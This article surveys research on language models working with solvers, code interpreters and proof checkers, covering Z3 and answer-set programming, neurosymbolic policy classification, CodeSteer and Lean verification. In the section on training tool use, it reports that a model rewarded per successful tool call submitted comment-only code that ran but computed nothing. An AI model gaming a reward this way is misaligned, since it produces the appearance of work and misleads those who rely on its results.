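Wang and colleagues call the solver's advantage on the generated problems an upper bound. A program built each problem in formal logic before a language model put it into sentences, so the sentences may have been unusually easy to translate back. They also discarded problems on which a language model's answer from the sentences disagreed with the solver's. This probably favoured text, because some of the discarded problems would have been hard to solve in text.

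The solver's advantage also depends on whether the model can write the formal language. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% on ProofWriter in text but only 45.0% with the solver. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 produced almost no usable translations because they kept trying to solve the problems in prose.

### Policies and legal texts

Many documents have a logical structure built from terms that no solver can evaluate. A content policy might ban a post if it addresses a group, targets that group for a characteristic such as nationality, and contains bias, violence or a call for genocide. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rule is

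$$\text{group} \wedge \text{target} \wedge (\text{bias} \vee \text{violence} \vee \text{genocide})$$

Software can evaluate a content policy written as a logical formula, but deciding whether a post meets a condition such as showing bias takes judgement. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (Oh, Stern and colleagues, 2026) describes Logitext, a system in which a language model judges each condition and the solver Z3 combines the judgements. Logitext can also generate posts. Z3 chooses a combination of true and false conditions that satisfies the policy, the model writes a post to match, and further model calls check each condition and request changes.

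Handling the logic themselves made small models much worse at classifying a given post, but the loss shrank in stronger models. The loss remained severe when models had to list every combination of conditions that satisfies a policy, where GPT-5 missed more than 99% of the combinations that Z3 could find.

That figure makes GPT-5's performance look worse than it is. The example policy has only seven valid combinations, but one with 20 alternative grounds for removal would have more than a million, so a model that correctly listed thousands of them would still miss over 99%. Most people would never want such a list in prose, and GPT-5 could write a short program to produce it. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how well GPT-5 reasons logically, though it is good evidence that exhaustive listing should be done with a program.

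The classification results are more relevant to ordinary use, and they are mixed. With GPT-4o on five legal tasks, plain prompting with examples averaged 61%, Logitext 59%, and having the model write and run a complete program 29%. On five other language tasks, the averages were 68%, 64% and 51%, in the same order. Logitext beat plain prompting on seven of the ten tasks, but its losses were larger than its gains. The worst was on a task about companies' supply-chain disclosures, where accuracy fell from 72% to 33%.

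Oh and colleagues give two reasons for such losses. Sometimes the model misjudged a single condition, though it classified the document correctly when it read the whole text. In other cases the text listed "x, y, and z" as examples, but the formula required all three. Both reasons favour text when the wording is loose, because one wrong judgement can make a strict formula give the wrong answer, while a reader can weigh that judgement against the rest of the document.

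### The choice of solver

A problem can also favour one solver over another. Rules with exceptions are the clearest example, because standard logic handles them badly. Given that birds fly unless they are penguins, and that Tweety is a bird, most people conclude that Tweety flies, but take it back if they learn that Tweety is a penguin.

In Z3, the rule looks like this:

```python
from z3 import *

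bird, penguin, flies = Bools("bird penguin flies")
s = Solver()
s.add(bird, Implies(And(bird, Not(penguin)), flies))
s.add(Not(flies))
print(s.check())
```

The result is "sat", which means the premises allow a Tweety that doesn't fly. They don't rule out that Tweety is a penguin, so it does not follow that Tweety flies. It would follow if a model added `Not(penguin)` as a premise, but if Tweety later turned out to be a penguin, the premises would contradict each other. This kind of logic is monotonic, which means that a new premise can never remove a conclusion.

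Answer set programming (ASP) uses a different kind of "not":

```
bird(tweety).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not penguin(X).
```

Here `not penguin(X)` means that the program cannot derive that X is a penguin. An ASP solver therefore concludes that Tweety flies. Adding the line `penguin(tweety).` removes that conclusion without causing a contradiction.

Ishay and Lee had five language models write programs for Z3 and for Clingo, an ASP solver. The models revised their programs after seeing the solver's output, using the same procedure for both solvers. Neither prompt included a guide to the formal language. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

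| Problems | ASP | Z3 |
|---|---|---|
| Large logic grids | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Grids with up to 12 houses | 56.2 | 72.2 |
| Unusual Sudoku variants | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Block stacking with disguised names | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Exceptions: does it follow in every case? | 92.9 | 35.8 |
| Exceptions: does it follow in some case? | 84.3 | 35.0 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 82.1 | 60.1 |

Guessing would score about 33% on the two sets of questions about exceptions, so Z3 was almost useless there. Its programs returned "unknown" for most of the problems, just as the Tweety program leaves the question open. A model can get around this by adding a rule to the Z3 program that Tweety is a penguin only if the facts include it. That may be how o4-mini reached 80.0% with Z3 on the conflicting rules, where the other models scored between 49.5% and 64.0%.

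Ishay and Lee attribute Z3's lead on the large grids to training data, which contain much more Z3 code than ASP. The lead comes entirely from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 38% with ASP and 97% with Z3. Without that model, ASP would lead by 84.5% to 80.8%. A guide of about 2,600 tokens on the most common ASP constructs raised the ASP average for all five models from 75.2% to 88.5%. A guide eight times as long helped less across four sets of problems, and models left out more constraints when given it. So the ASP results on grids mostly reflect whether the model knows ASP, unlike Z3's results on exceptions, which reflect what Z3 can easily express.

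On one of these tasks, which involved conflicting rules with stated priorities, the five models averaged 84.7% when reasoning in text without a solver, slightly more than with ASP and far more than with Z3.

The choice between equations and a step-by-step program also depends on the problem. He-Yueya and colleagues' equations beat Python by 20 points on algebra problems, where the order of the steps is hard to find. On GSM8K, where the order is usually obvious, the equations scored 69.4%, against 70.2% for the original PAL prompt and 73.3% for an improved one. They also tested how much the solver contributed. When Codex wrote the equations but solved them itself without showing any working, its GSM8K score fell from 69.4% to 22.4%.

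Another version asked for a single equation. In one example, Mario and Luigi have 10 years of football between them, and Luigi has 3 more than Mario. The separate equations are $a + b = 10$ and $b = a + 3$. The single equation was $a = (10 - 3)/2$, which already contains the algebra meant for the solver. Single equations scored 57.5%, compared with 66.0% for the same prompt style with separate equations. A solver helps most when the model turns each sentence into one statement and leaves the solving to the solver.

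### The same model with and without a solver

Ishay and Lee's main experiment, which included the short ASP guide in the prompt, gives an unusually direct comparison for reasoning models. These are the percentage scores for two of those models.

| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, solver | o4-mini, text | o4-mini, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large logic grids | 74.7 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 95.0 |
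| Grids with up to 12 houses | 32.3 | 97.7 | 34.0 | 76.7 |
| Unusual Sudoku variants | 10.3 | 74.7 | 15.0 | 67.0 |
| Block stacking with disguised names | 83.7 | 98.3 | 81.0 | 72.7 |
| Exceptions: every case | 88.5 | 100.0 | 67.5 | 95.8 |
| Exceptions: some case | 61.0 | 93.8 | 69.7 | 84.0 |
| Conflicting rules with stated priorities | 89.8 | 96.3 | 88.2 | 85.2 |

The gains are largest on problems that require the most search. This is consistent with Amonkar and colleagues' finding that solvers had no general advantage on scheduling problems, where more of the difficulty lies in copying details correctly. Much of the gain here also came from revision, which raised average accuracy across all five models from 54.6% with each model's first program to 78.0%.

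These models date from 2025, and newer ones are harder to compare. GPT-5.4 did 11 points better in Tong and colleagues' test when Python ran its code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A single score doesn't show how much of the calculation ran in an interpreter, and 98% leaves little room to measure a difference.

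When both methods are accurate, saving tokens may be the better reason to use a tool. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, training models to use code at the right moments cut tokens by 30% to 50% while accuracy remained competitive. On the 12-by-12 grids, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 25,000 tokens per puzzle with or without the solver, but it solved all of them with the solver and none in text. The text traces grew with puzzle size up to 8 by 8 and then shortened, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiments.

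A tool doesn't always save tokens. For a short sum, setting up a program takes more tokens than doing the sum in text, and each failed program adds another round of writing. Longer searches favour a solver, because its trial placements use processor time but no tokens.

### Learning when to call a tool

A model usually isn't told whether code or text suits a question better. In *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 100% on multiplying large numbers when it had to write code for every question, 75% with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which let it choose, and 8% when it answered in text. But always writing code lowered its score from 88% to 72% on questions about dates and from 52% to 32% on block stacking.

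CodeSteer is an 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues trained to direct a larger one. It first prompts the larger model to use text or code. After each result, it can accept the answer, prompt for a better program or switch methods, for up to five rounds. In one check, the larger model writes code to verify its answer. Another check flags programs that do no real computation, such as one that only prints an answer.

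On 37 tasks, CodeSteer raised GPT-4o's average score from 53.3 to 86.4, compared with 82.7 for the reasoning model o1 working in text. Chen and colleagues divided each score by the best score any method achieved on that task, so these averages are not percentages of correct answers. Choosing the method well explains only part of the gain, since a similar model that chose between text and code once, with no later rounds, reached 77.9. CodeSteer without self-verification reached 75.0. The full system did nearly as well on tasks absent from its training (81.3) as on the others (88.1).

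The results by task roughly match the break-even comparison. GPT-4o with CodeSteer scored 100% on standard Sudoku, where o1 scored 0%, but only 52% on block stacking, where o1 scored 100%. CodeSteer took about 64 seconds per question on one GPU and 45 on four, faster than o1 or DeepSeek-R1. It used fewer tokens than DeepSeek-R1 but more than the simpler prompting methods, mostly in rounds that failed.

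Other researchers have trained the model to decide when to use code. In one such method, ReTool, as described in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), the model first learns to imitate 2,000 mathematical solutions that mix text with code. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts new problems and learns from a reward. The prompt allows it to run Python "selectively", so it also learns when to do so. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) applied this kind of training to 144 reasoning and planning tasks. Its 14-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-4o, whether GPT-4o used text alone or OpenAI's Code Interpreter.

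The reward for tool use must be chosen carefully. *CodeDance* (2025) reports that when developers rewarded every successful tool call, the model submitted code containing only comments, which runs without error but computes nothing. A reward for correct answers avoids this problem, but it can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports on training a model to use tools for Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. During training, the average number of working tool calls rose from below one per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose with it. Most of the improvement came on problems that the model had already solved in some of its 16 attempts. Problems that it had never solved remained difficult because there were no successful attempts to reward. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), by contrast,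 reports that a code interpreter extends the range of problems a model can solve, although the training can be unstable.

### Checking an argument by machine

The model can also find an answer or an argument in text and have a program check it. Checking a seating plan is easy because the program only has to test it against each rule. Showing that no plan satisfies all the rules requires a proof. Lean, the proof language that Kim and colleagues used, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions by fixed rules.

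With this arrangement, a model no longer needs a high chance of getting every step right, because the checker rejects failures and the model can try again. If one attempt in ten succeeds and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. Translation also becomes less of a burden, because a mistake in translating the proof only makes the proof fail. The dangerous mistakes are those in the statement and its assumptions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. This matters most in research, where nobody has an answer to compare with. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

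In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, build an SMT solver with no human-written code. The solver handles only statements about equality and unspecified functions. For example, it can conclude from $a = b$ that $f(a) = f(b)$ without knowing what $f$ is. It solved 7,468 standard test problems, nearly as many as the 7,500 solved by Z3.

A model can contribute something that a search can't, as one group of problems shows. In these problems, either $x_0 = y_0 = x_1$ or $x_0 = z_0 = x_1$, the same pattern links $x_1$ to $x_2$ and so on, but the first $x$ is supposed to differ from the last. An ordinary solver tries every combination of routes, of which there are $2^n$ for $n$ links. Janota and Olšák described the difficulty and asked the model for a remedy. It wrote a step that finds equalities common to both routes, such as $x_0 = x_1$, and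 adds them to the problem. Once every link has been treated this way, the contradiction is immediate.

When a problem had a solution, a reference solver could check it. When the new solver reported that none existed, it also had to produce a proof for Lean to check. Janota and Olšák found this the hardest part. The model often misjudged which steps Lean's automatic tools could fill in, and they eventually had to give the model an example proof. Lean certified only 285 of 4,169 proofs (about 7%). The others failed because an automatic tool could not complete a step or because Lean ran out of time or memory. Lean found no wrong proofs, but the proofs it couldn't finish checking don't show that the solver's answers were right.

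The certificates also have a limit that more computing power would not remove. The new solver writes the problem's assumptions into the Lean file as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If the solver copied one incorrectly, Lean could certify a valid proof about a different problem.

Using a language model as the checker avoids the need for formal proofs, but the check is much less strict. In Ishay and Lee's system, the model itself determined when to accept a solver's output. Of the 989 answers Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 50 were wrong, as were more than a third of the 667 that DeepSeek-V3 accepted.
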